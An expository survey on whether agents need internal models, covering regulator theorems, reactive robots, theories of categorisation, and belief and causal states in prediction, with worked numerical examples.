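Suppose the delivery robot passes the lift every morning and later collects a parcel for an upper floor. The lift takes 2 minutes if it is working. If it is broken, the robot has to turn back, and the trip takes 10 minutes. The robot can also use a ramp, which takes 6 minutes with an ordinary parcel and 9 with a heavy one.

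| What the robot registers | Chance that the lift is broken | Expected time by lift | Best route, ordinary parcel | Best route, heavy parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors opening | 0.1 | 2.8 min | Lift | Lift |
| A queue | 0.6 | 6.8 min | Ramp | Lift |
| A warning light | 0.9 | 9.2 min | Ramp | Ramp |
| A repair trolley | 0.9 | 9.2 min | Ramp | Ramp |

If all the parcels are ordinary, the robot needs to store only one of two values, "lift" or "ramp". If some are heavy, it needs three possible values, because a queue and a warning light now call for different routes. It never needs to distinguish the warning light from the trolley, because both give the same probability and so lead to the same choice for any parcel.

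The general proof follows the same pattern. If two observations give the same probabilities for S, the same choices are best after both, and storing them separately would waste memory. If they give different probabilities, and the best actions differ in at least one possible task, the regulator has to store them differently. When there is such a task for every pair of different probability distributions, M matches P(S | X) one to one. The robot could store the labels A, B and C instead of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but it needs exactly one label for each probability.

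This proof depends on the robot facing a variety of tasks. With a single known task, the robot could store its decision and forget the evidence. Richens and colleagues also rely on a range of goals to recover a model from a capable agent's choices.

Wentworth's result has two limits. First, M represents the present state of the lift, with the appropriate uncertainty, which falls short of a world model in the strict sense. The robot uses the travel times that connect each route with its result only when it chooses, and the proof doesn't require it to store them in any particular form. Second, the result applies only to a regulator that chooses perfectly. A robot that treated a queue like an opening door would take the lift when carrying an ordinary parcel and lose only 0.8 minutes on average. If that loss is acceptable, the robot doesn't need to distinguish the two.

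### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby preferred regulators that detect the cause of a disturbance before it does harm. When cold air hits a cow, its skin senses the change and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled. The cow's brain also has a reserve mechanism that acts only after the blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby called this second method, error-controlled regulation, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. A room thermostat works this way, since it measures the room's temperature and not the weather outside.

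Control engineers use error-controlled regulators everywhere, and they have their own result about models. Suppose a draught would cool a room by 10 degrees. A proportional controller responds with heating in proportion to the error. If its gain is 9, it provides 9 degrees of heating for every degree that the room is too cold. The room settles at 1 degree below the target, where the controller cancels 9 of the draught's 10 degrees. The textbook chapter *PID Control* gives the general formula, which for this room is

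error = disturbance / (1 + gain) = 10 / (1 + 9) = 1

A gain of 99 would cut the error to 0.1, but in practice a high gain tends to make the temperature swing up and down. No gain can remove the error completely, because this controller provides no heating when the error is zero.

An integrator solves the problem by keeping a running total of past errors. Suppose that at each step it adds five times the current error to its total, and the controller supplies extra heating equal to that total. The total goes from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, while the error falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Eventually the total settles at 10, where the extra heating cancels the constant draught and the error is zero. Boyd explains in his lecture notes *Integral action* that such a controller counteracts any constant disturbance, though too strong an integrator can make the system unstable.

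If an engineer had set the extra heating to 10 by hand, it would have worked for a draught of only one strength. The integrator works for constant draughts of any strength because it reproduces their unchanging pattern. But if the draught grows by 1 degree at every step, the total lags behind and the room stays 0.2 degrees too cold. Removing that error requires a second integrator, which can reproduce steady growth. A draught that comes and goes rhythmically requires a component that oscillates at the same rate.

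The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham generalized this in 1976 as the internal model principle. They proved it for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. If a controller removes the error completely, and still does so when certain properties of the system change slightly, it must use feedback from the outcome and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. When the disturbance follows a pattern that the controller can reproduce, error-controlled regulation leaves variation in the outcome only until the controller settles, whereas Conant and Ashby had claimed that it always leaves some.

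*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) extended the idea to a very general class of systems. Wonham assumes that the outside world drives the controller only when there is an error. Once the error is zero, the controller runs without outside input, but it must still cancel a disturbance that may be changing. It can do this only if its states change in step with the disturbance.

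The copy includes only the differences between states that affect the controller. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explainer, points out that the proof requires the controller's behaviour over time to reveal which state the whole system started in. If two states never lead to a difference in the controller, the theorist has to merge them before applying the theorem.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, consider it a strong assumption that the controller runs on its own. If there is noise and the target is a range such as 19 to 21 degrees, the controller has to keep reacting to keep the temperature within it. They also find it hard to justify in practice the assumption that each state of the environment eventually goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Without this second assumption, they can show only that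 the controller models the environment, the regulated system and itself taken together. They define a model as a mapping that a theorist draws between two systems from the outside, not as a mechanism inside the controller.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the internal model can be very limited. The integrator in effect predicts that the draught will continue. It cannot compare turning up the heating with closing a window, so it is not a world model in the strict sense.

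### Robots that react directly to the world

Meanwhile, other researchers were designing agents that seemed to manage without models. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines, starting with very simple ones. One has a light sensor on each side at the front, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp to the left makes the left sensor speed up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and goes faster as it approaches. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side instead, the vehicle turns away. An observer might call the first vehicle aggressive and the second cowardly, although each has little more than two sensors, two motors and two wires.

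Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built real robots on similar lines. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described a design in which many simple behaviours run side by side, each connected directly to the world through sensors and motors. He rejected the usual design, in which separate units for perception, reasoning and action pass representations to one another. In his robot Allen, the lowest layer made the robot move away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Jordanous (2020) notes that Brooks also wanted to stop using specially prepared test environments, and his robots operated unsupervised in ordinary offices.

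Another of the robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. The part of Herbert that found a can moved the robot into position, and the arm started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, so the two parts didn't need to exchange a message. In 1991 Brooks summed up the approach by saying that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again has less need to remember or predict, and what it sees is up to date.

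In work published in 2003, Randall Beer used simulated evolution to design agents that moved left and right beneath falling objects and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Each agent had seven distance sensors and a small neural network. The successful agents moved back and forth under an object before they caught or avoided it, so they told the shapes apart partly by how their sensor readings changed as they moved. Activity in the network carried over from one moment to the next, so the agents were not purely reactive. But Beer could explain their behaviour through the interaction of network, body and environment, without first assuming that they contained a model of falling objects.

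These agents are good evidence against the claim that all successful behaviour requires a predictive model. Herbert is especially convincing because it worked in rooms that nobody had arranged for it. However, all of these agents had a narrow range of tasks. Braitenberg's simplest vehicles approach or avoid a light, Herbert collected any can it came across, and Beer's agent sorted two shapes. Herbert had no way to fetch a can from a particular office on request. Looking again also fails when the current view lacks information the agent needs, as at the delivery robot's two identical forks.

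### Beliefs in the eye of the observer

Virgo and colleagues tried to reconcile these examples with Conant and Ashby's intuition. They describe the agent and its environment as two connected machines that change in discrete steps without randomness. An observer represents the agent's goal by choosing a "good set" of combined states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains what they call a regulating set, a set of combined states that the system never leaves once inside.

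Suppose a thermostat's goal is to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 and off at 21, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The system then cycles through four combined states of heater and temperature, which form a regulating set: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

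To find the thermostat's "beliefs", the observer lists the temperatures that occur in this set with each of its internal states. The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. These "beliefs" also change reasonably. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20 and then heated it would expect 20 or 21, and after reading 21 would conclude that it was at 21. At the same reading, the thermostat switches off and its "belief" becomes 20 or 21, which is less precise but still correct. The definition allows an agent to forget information in this way, as long as it never rules out a temperature that is still possible.

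Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply its goal is being met. Their theorem drops Conant and Ashby's simplicity requirement and does not require the agent to see the whole environment. It also applies to an animal regulating its own body temperature, and even then the beliefs are about the animal's environment.

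This generality means that the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the only belief an observer can attribute to it is that the door is in one of the states in the regulating set, and this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and place many artificial life agents, including Braitenberg's and Beer's, between the two. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that an engineer should start by building a model.

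Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can describe every successful regulator as having beliefs, at least for systems of this kind, but they do so by openly changing the meaning of "model". Conant and Ashby had warned in 1970 that one could make almost any assertion true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions. Brooks and the researchers he criticised disagreed about what a robot needs to have inside it. The theorem can't resolve that disagreement, because it applies to any robot that succeeds, whether it plans with a map or merely reacts.

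An observer who knows how the room behaves can predict that, at 21 degrees, it would reach 22 if the heater stayed on. The thermostat stores only whether the heater is on or off, and no part of it could make that prediction. Its switching rule works without predictions, but only for the temperatures that someone built into it. If its owner wanted the room at 17 degrees by midnight using as little electricity as possible, the thermostat would need either a new rule from outside or a way to work out what the heater would do.

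## Why generalising means ignoring differences, and where categories come from, from 1969

An engineer decides which readings a thermostat treats alike, but a rat or a learning program has to work out for itself which situations belong together, even though no two are exactly the same. Grouping the situations that have most in common works only if some properties count more than others. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every property counts equally, any two different things have exactly as much in common as any other two.

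### The ugly duckling theorem

Watanabe named his theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story of a young swan that grows up among ducklings. Suppose we have two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. A predicate is a description that is true or false of each bird, such as "is white". Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, treats predicates that necessarily apply to the same things as a single predicate. Otherwise, having three sides and having three angles would count as two similarities between triangles. With only these birds to describe, a predicate amounts to a list of the birds it is true of. Each bird is either on the list or off it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates.

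| Birds the predicate is true of | Shared by A and B | Shared by A and D | Shared by B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | |
| A | | | |
| B | | | |
| D | | | |
| A, B | Yes | | |
| A, D | | Yes | |
| B, D | | | Yes |
| A, B, D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every pair shares exactly two predicates, so the two swans have no more in common than a swan and a duckling. With any number of birds, all pairs still share equally many predicates, because a shared predicate must include both birds and can include or omit each of the others. With n birds, there are 2ⁿ predicates and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them. For ten birds, that is 256 out of 1,024.

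The trouble seems to come from odd predicates such as "is swan A or the duckling". Some philosophers would exclude these, arguing that they don't correspond to real properties. Blumson argues that several versions of this solution fail. If only the most specific predicates are real, each one picks out a single bird, so no two birds share a property. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed properties joined by "and" but not by "or" or "not". This leaves each thing with only one property, so again no two things have any in common.

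Blumson's own solution is to keep all the predicates but give them different weights. He measures resemblance by dividing the total weight of the properties two things share by the total weight of the properties either has. With equal weights, this gives 2/6, or one third, for every pair of birds. If the predicate true of only A and B, which amounts to "is a swan", counts five times as much as each of the others, the resemblance between the swans rises to 6/10, while that between either swan and the duckling falls to 2/10.

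Philosophers disagree about what these weights represent. Nelson Goodman thought they reflected what people find important, whereas David Lewis thought some properties were objectively more natural than others. The choice of weights can change which things count as most alike. The psychologist Douglas Medin and colleagues pointed out in 1993 that if "striped" is weighted heavily enough, a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse.

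### Why a learner needs a bias

In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) grouped his ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the two predicates fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds dug up after that date.

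In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell showed that learning programs in general face this problem. Suppose a program learns that swan A bites and the duckling doesn't, and must predict whether swan B bites. If any of the eight predicates could describe the birds that bite, two fit the evidence: "A" and "A, B". Only the second includes B, so the program has no basis for a prediction.

More examples don't help the program classify cases it hasn't seen. For every rule that fits the examples and includes a new case, another rule fits them just as well and differs only in leaving that case out, so the rules that fit are always evenly split on whether to include it.

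Mitchell used "bias" to mean any reason to prefer one rule to another apart from its fit with the examples. A learner without a bias can only repeat what it has been told. He listed several possible sources of bias, including knowledge of the subject, a preference for simple rules, and the intended use of the result.

Watanabe and Mitchell showed that an agent needs some weighting to generalise, but not that the weighting must come from its goals. A preference for simplicity would provide one, and so would eyes that register colour but not the date on which someone examined a stone.

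### Categories that help with prediction

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch looked for the source of the weighting in the world itself. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that some attributes tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur, so someone who has seen only the feathers can reasonably guess that the creature has wings. They therefore rejected the view that the world is a continuum which each culture divides arbitrarily, which would be reasonable if every attribute were equally likely to occur with every other.

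Narrow categories allow more predictions, since knowing that something is a kitchen chair reveals more about it than knowing that it is furniture. But they also require keeping track of more distinctions. Rosch and colleagues proposed that people therefore settle on a basic level in between, such as "chair".

To make this precise, they used cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. A category's cue validity is the sum of the cue validities of the attributes its members share. Suppose a shop sells two kitchen chairs, two armchairs, two kitchen tables, two desks and eight hand tools. All the furniture stands on the floor, only the chairs have a seat and a back, and only the kitchen chairs and kitchen tables have a wipe-clean surface.

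| Category | Cue validity of the attributes all members share | Total | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | Floor 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Chair | Floor 0.5, seat 1, back 1 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| Kitchen chair | Floor 0.25, seat 0.5, back 0.5, surface 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.45 |

"Chair" has the highest total. "Furniture" has a lower total because its members have little in common, and so does "kitchen chair", because kitchen chairs share most of their attributes with other chairs.

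The result depends on which attributes go into the sum. Anything with a seat is certainly furniture, so if the sum included attributes that only some members have, "furniture" would score 4 and win easily. Corter and Gluck (1992), who review several measures of this kind, favour one that avoids the difficulty. Their category utility measures how much a category helps someone guess an object's attributes:

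category utility = P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

Here P(c) is the proportion of objects in category c, P(f) is the proportion with attribute f, and P(f | c) is the proportion of the category's members with that attribute. The attribute proportions are squared because the measure assumes that people guess each attribute as often as it occurs. In the last column of the table, "chair" still scores highest, though only just ahead of "furniture".

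Rosch and colleagues tested the idea of a basic level on common objects. They gave 200 students the names of objects at three levels, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair", and asked them to list attributes. They counted only attributes listed by at least six of the 20 students given each name. Students listed far more attributes for chairs than for furniture, but few extra ones for kitchen chairs. In other experiments, the basic level was the broadest at which objects had similar shapes and people used similar movements to handle them. Children learned the names of basic objects first.

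Studies of plant names in various languages had led Rosch and colleagues to expect the basic level for plants and animals to be "maple" or "trout", but for their students it was "tree" and "fish". Maples share attributes that other trees lack, but the students hadn't learned many of them. The basic level therefore depends on what the person knows as well as on how attributes occur together in the world.

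Rosch and colleagues also wrote that an organism gains by not telling things apart when the difference is "irrelevant for the purposes at hand", but they did not work out how different purposes would change the categories.

### How far to generalise from one experience

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for a simpler case, in which an animal has had one experience and meets something slightly different. He found that the probability of treating the new thing like the old one falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

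g(d) = e^(−kd)

The constant k sets how quickly generalisation falls with distance. The distance is psychological, so Shepard inferred it from the responses rather than measuring it physically. He looked for an arrangement of the stimuli in a few dimensions that would let a single curve fit all the data. The law held for people and pigeons, and for stimuli as different as colours and speech sounds.

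Shepard explained the curve as a sensible response to not knowing how far a category extends. Say a bird eats a berry and finds it good. Berries within some range of sizes are good, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range is or where in it this berry falls. If the range is s millimetres wide, the probability that a berry d millimetres larger is also good is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. Suppose widths of 2, 4 and 6 millimetres are equally likely. Averaged over these widths, the probability is 69% for a berry 1 millimetre larger, and 39%, 25% and 11% for berries 2, 3 and 4 millimetres larger. The probability falls roughly exponentially as the difference in size grows, and Shepard showed that many other assumptions about the range lead to nearly the same curve.

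The bird is predicting a consequence, and the same reasoning would apply if the berry had made it sick. But the law takes the distances as given, so something must already have made size matter more to the bird than, say, which branch the berry hung from. Shepard thought evolution had done much of this by fitting animals' sense of similarity to the world they live in.

### Categories made for a goal

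Some useful categories cut across the natural bundles of attributes. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) studied categories that people put together to achieve a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale or things to take from a burning house. People would not normally group children, pets and family heirlooms, which have little in common, but during a fire they belong together because they are all precious.

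Barsalou compared ad hoc categories with common ones such as fruit and furniture. People had weaker associations in memory between an ad hoc category and its members, as one would expect of a category they had only just thought of. Yet they judged some members to be better examples than others, and these differences were as marked as in common categories. For example, a pet seems a more typical thing to save from a fire than a toaster does, just as a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin.

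Rosch and Mervis (1975) argued in *Family Resemblances* that the most typical members of ordinary categories have the most attributes in common with the rest of their category and the fewest in common with other categories. They asked people to list attributes for items whose typicality others had rated, and found strong correlations between the ratings and the number of shared attributes.

In 1985 Barsalou tested this answer on categories that serve goals, such as "foods to eat on a diet". Participants rated how typical each member was of its category. He also collected ratings of how similar it was to the other members, how often people encountered it as a member, and how close it came to an ideal, which for diet foods is having no calories. Similarity to the other members predicted typicality in ordinary categories but not in goal-based ones. Closeness to the ideal and how often people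 encountered the item as a member predicted typicality in both. General familiarity with the item predicted it in neither.

Celery can therefore be the best example of a diet food without resembling the average one. The ideal diet food is at the edge of the category, or even beyond it, because fewer calories always serve the goal better. The finding for ordinary categories is more surprising, since it suggests that people's uses for things affect even categories like fruit.

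These were correlations, so a second experiment tested for causes by teaching people new categories. It found that ideals and average members can both cause something to seem typical, and that context affects which of them does. A goal can therefore supply the weighting that Watanabe's theorem requires, at short notice and for things that otherwise have little in common. This does not yet show that goals produced the category "bird".

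### The question behind the category

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Disguised Queries* describes an imaginary factory where a worker sorts blue, furry eggs called bleggs from smooth red cubes called rubes. Bleggs are useful because about 98% contain vanadium. The other 2% contain palladium, as rubes do. The category is a good guide to vanadium content even in unusual cases, since 95% of purple bleggs contain vanadium. Almost all bleggs also glow faintly in the dark, and those with palladium glow just as often as the rest.

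If a scanner finds palladium in an object that looks like a normal blegg, someone who wants the metal should put it with the rubes, while someone who wants to know whether it will glow should treat it as a blegg. Once both questions are answered, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is "really" a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that when people ask whether something belongs to a category, they are usually trying to answer some other question, and that without one they would have no reason to care.

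The factory thought experiment shows how prediction and goals can both contribute to categories, but it isn't evidence of how people actually form them. The worker's purpose determines which question to ask, but neither that purpose nor the labels used can change which objects contain vanadium. A participant in an online discussion of Watanabe's theorem similarly said that an agent's values determine which properties it cares about, and the distribution of those properties in the world then determines which groupings work.

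### Concepts as tools for getting rewards

Kaj Sotala's *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015) gave goals a larger role. A creature in a changing environment can't rely on a fixed set of responses, so it has to learn which situations lead to rewards. Sotala argued that concepts are tools for learning this.

Suppose an action in state s1 earns a reward of 5. States s2, s3, s4 and s5 bring no reward, but in each, one action leads to s1. If delayed rewards aren't discounted, all four have a value of 5. Sotala expects the creature to form a single concept that covers s2 to s5, and to represent it as closer to s1 than to states many actions away. For a hungry person, the four states might be standing at a fridge, a café counter, a fruit tree and a vending machine, and the concept would be something like "food within reach".

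However, states with the same value can require different actions, as the two forks do on the delivery robot's way to the mail room. A robot that stored only the concept "worth 8 points" would have no way to choose the correct turn. Grouping s2 to s5 is safe if the same action works in all of them, or if the agent also stores how they differ.

As evidence, Sotala cited a DeepMind program that had learned to play 29 of 49 Atari games at human level or better. Researchers had plotted its internal representations of screens from Space Invaders. Some screens that looked quite different were close together because they had similar values, while some that looked alike were far apart because their values differed. But the program learned only by estimating values, so we should expect its representations to reflect them. One reader of the essay doubted that the program had any concept of a ship or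 a shield, and asked whether it would cope if the ship fired down from the top of the screen.

If concepts are tools, people should revise them when that helps them get what they value. Sotala gives the example of land ownership, where height made little difference until aeroplanes arrived. Landowners could then have insisted that their rights extended to the sky, but that would have made flying almost impossible, and a plane high overhead did them no harm. Sotala later extended the idea to values themselves in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, which defines them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function.

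Another essay in the series, which Sotala (2019) collected as *Concept Safety*, treats whole world models as tools. An agent may have several, and the most accurate is not always the best one to use. In Sotala's example, an AI system in conversation can predict the other person's responses with a rough psychological model that takes one second and is right 80% of the time, or a detailed one that takes five seconds and is right 95% of the time. If a correct prediction earns 10 points and each second of waiting takes away half a point, the rough model averages 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 points and the detailed one 9.5 − 2.5 = 7. If each second takes away only a tenth of a point, the detailed model averages 9 points and the rough one 7.9.

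This is close to the trade-off that Ho and colleagues later used to explain which obstacles people notice in a maze. Sotala adds that the agent's current model also affects its judgement about whether to switch to another, so the agent would never replace a model that always led it to rate that model best. He suggests that a simpler, model-free process could record how much reward each model has brought in each kind of situation, and favour the successful ones. He thinks the human brain may do something similar, but calls this very speculative.

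A commenter objected that the less accurate model is preferable only because it takes less computation. A physicist deciding whether to jump out of a window uses everyday physics because a quantum-mechanical calculation would take too long. If both models took equally little computation, the agent would do better with the more accurate one, provided it could relate the results to its goals. On this view, goals determine which predictions an agent needs, and limited resources explain why it settles for a rough model.

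### Learning with no reward in view

In a caveat to his essay, Sotala wrote that people also seem to learn concepts without rewards, by automatically building models of their surroundings. As children grow up, for example, they come to distinguish how much a glass holds from how tall it is. People are also curious, and enjoy finding concepts that summarise what they have seen more compactly. But most people find some subjects fascinating and others dull, which suggested to him that rewards still guide curiosity.

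One commenter thought this conceded too little. He argued that in much concept formation, brain cells that are active together simply become more strongly connected. Something like a reward may operate in single cells, he said, but that doesn't mean the whole person is being rewarded. Another commenter suggested that learning depends less on reward in brain areas close to the senses and more in areas close to the reward circuits.

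The experiments on latent learning support the commenters, because the rats learned about mazes that did not yet offer any food or water they wanted. We could count satisfying their curiosity as a reward, but if all learning counts as its own reward, the claim that rewards shape concepts no longer rules anything out.

Learning of this kind may still serve goals indirectly. A rat that isn't thirsty today will be thirsty tomorrow, and it can't know in advance which facts about the maze it will need. It makes sense for an animal in that position to learn concepts that predict many things at once, and animals with different goals might learn much the same ones.

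## What prediction requires an agent to remember, from the 1960s

An animal that cannot know which facts it will need tomorrow could try to remember everything that helps it predict. It would keep every difference between histories that changes what it should expect next and forget the rest, a standard that does not depend on any goal. Control theorists, physicists and computer scientists have worked out what such a memory would contain, beginning with agents that cannot see the state of their surroundings.

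### Belief states

In *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, Åström (1965) set out a general framework for this problem. Operations researchers developed it under the name partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Kaelbling and colleagues later brought their methods into artificial intelligence. The agent in a POMDP is never certain of the state, but it knows how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and how likely each state is to produce each observation. From this knowledge and its history, it can calculate a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world.

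In Kaelbling and colleagues' example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. After either choice, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again. The agent can also listen, which loses it 1 point and indicates the tiger's true position 85% of the time.

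At first, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. Suppose the agent hears it on the left. A tiger on the left would produce this sound with a probability of 0.85, and a tiger on the right with a probability of 0.15. The new probability that it is on the left is

(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

If the agent listens again and the second sound agrees, it repeats the calculation starting from 0.85:

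(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the second sound disagrees, the probability returns to 0.5.

Opening the door on the right is worth −45 points on average before the agent has listened, −6.5 after one sound from the left and about +6.7 after two. An agent that remembered only the tiger's most likely position would have the same memory after one sound as after two, so it would have no basis for listening again after the first sound and opening the door after the second. Listening takes a point from the agent's score and does not affect the tiger, so it is worthwhile only because it changes the agent's belief.

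When actions do change the state, the update has to allow for that too. The general rule is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the action and o is the observation that followed. The sum over the old states s is the probability of the new state given the action alone. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was more likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

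Kaelbling and colleagues apply the rule to an agent in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The agent starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. If it tries to move east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of being on those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has seen only identical squares, but it can conclude that it is probably on square 4, past the goal.

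An agent can choose the best action from the belief state alone. In a POMDP, the past affects later observations and rewards only through the present state, and the belief state contains all the information the history gives about that state. The same choices are therefore optimal after any two histories that give the same probabilities, as in Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem.

But an agent may need to remember less. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy for the tiger problem is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the other side. The agent can follow this policy with a counter that runs from −2 to 2, without calculating a probability. If its hearing is right only 65% of the time, it needs a lead of five, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.96 that the tiger is on the side with more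 sounds.

Each value of this counter matches one belief state, so we could say that the agent stores its beliefs with different labels. Some tasks do not require even this memory. A delivery robot that only ever goes to the charging point turns left at both forks, so it does not need to track which one it has reached. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) notes that the classical results show only that belief states can support the best behaviour, and proves that some families of tasks make this kind of memory necessary.

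### Grouping histories by their futures

To calculate a belief state, an agent needs a list of the possible hidden states, but different lists can account for the same observations equally well. In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed a definition of state that does without the list. It applies to an observer who watches a process without affecting it. Two histories h and h′ count as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

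P(future | h) = P(future | h′), for every possible future

The resulting groups of histories are called causal states.

Suppose a light flashes once a second, and a hidden mechanism chooses the colours by tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the light flashes green once, and if it lands tails, the light flashes red twice. The mechanism then tosses the coin again. An observer sees only the colours, for example green, red, red, green, green, red, red, red, red, green.

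After a green flash, the next is equally likely to be green or red. Red flashes come in pairs, so after the first of a pair the next is certain to be red, and after the second either color is again equally likely. Once an observer has seen a green flash, there are therefore exactly two causal states, depending on whether the number of red flashes since the last green one is even or odd. A switch that flips at every red flash can keep track of the current state. A full record of the last ten flashes would work less well, because if all ten were red, the observer could not tell whether the number since the last green flash was even or odd.

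Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the causal states are the smallest summary that predicts as well as the full history. They measured size by entropy, as Conant and Ashby did for the outcomes of regulation. The light is in the even state two thirds of the time and the odd state one third, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. An observer who counted every red flash since the last green one would predict equally well but store an average of 2.92 bits.

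The proof compares the causal states with any rival summary. If a rival put some even and some odd histories in the same group, its prediction for that group would mix "certainly red" with "equally likely to be red or green". On average, that mixture leaves more uncertainty than knowing which prediction applies. A rival that predicts as well as the full history must therefore keep each of its groups within a single causal state. For example, the counts 0, 2 and 4 each fall within the even state. The count determines the causal state, so it contains at least as much information. If a rival contains exactly as much information as the causal states, its groups are the causal states under different names, apart from histories with zero probability.

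Shalizi and Crutchfield also showed that the current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state, so the observer doesn't need to go back to the full history. But they noted that causal states are the smallest summary only for predicting futures of every length. An observer who looks only five steps ahead can merge two histories that give the same probabilities for the next five observations, even if they differ on the sixth.

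The name "causal" can also mislead. *Causal blankets* (2020) cautions that when part of a system is hidden, these states guarantee good predictions but not knowledge of what would happen if someone intervened.

### Adding actions

A person watching a light has no decisions to make, but *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) develops a similar idea for agents that act. It describes an agent's situation using the probabilities of tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "turn left, then see the mail room", and its probability is the chance of making those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation lists the probabilities of a few tests, chosen so that the probability of every other test can be calculated from them.

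Their example has five positions in a row and two actions. "Float" moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it past the end of the row. "Reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes a 1 if it resets the system from that end, and a 0 otherwise.

| Floats since the last reset | Chance of a 1 if the agent resets now | Chance of a 1 if it floats once, then resets |
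|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

No two rows have the same pair of numbers, however long the table grows, so the pair identifies the row and therefore the probability of every other test. A belief state would use five probabilities, one for each position. But the rule for getting from one pair to the next is complicated. If the probability of every other test has to be a weighted sum of the chosen tests' probabilities, this example needs five tests. Littman and colleagues proved that such a linear version never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has hidden states.

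An agent can check its prediction for a test by carrying out the test, but it can't check a hidden state because it has access only to its observations. Littman and colleagues hoped that this difference would make predictive state representations easier to learn. *Learning Predictive State Representations*, by Singh, Littman and colleagues, later introduced the first algorithm for learning them.

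The 2001 paper covers prediction but not reward, an omission that can matter when the agent does not observe its reward. Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a vase and cannot sense whether it breaks. A bumpy route and a smooth one could lead to the same predictions about all later observations, but the robot should fetch a replacement only after the bumpy one. A memory designed only to predict observations could treat the two histories as the same.

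### Simplifying a world without changing its predictions

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the reward be part of what the model predicts. The paper is about simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. Such a world should take little compute to run, but an agent inside it should be unable to distinguish it from the environment it imitates. Testing a simple robot, for example, doesn't require simulating the quantum physics of the whole planet.

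Merging states that behave alike can shrink a simulation. Two states can be merged if, for every action, they have the same outcome probabilities and the same probability of moving into each group of merged states. Merging them doesn't change the simulation's predictions.

The same procedure works on an agent's memory. An agent could treat its entire history as the state, then merge any histories after which every sequence of actions has the same probable results. The merged groups are causal states extended to include actions, and they form a world model in the strict sense. Rosas and colleagues proved that every fully predictive model that contains only information from the past reduces to these same states, so two perfect predictors with quite different hidden states must still encode the same distinctions. They connect this result to the belief states that other researchers have found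 inside trained neural networks.

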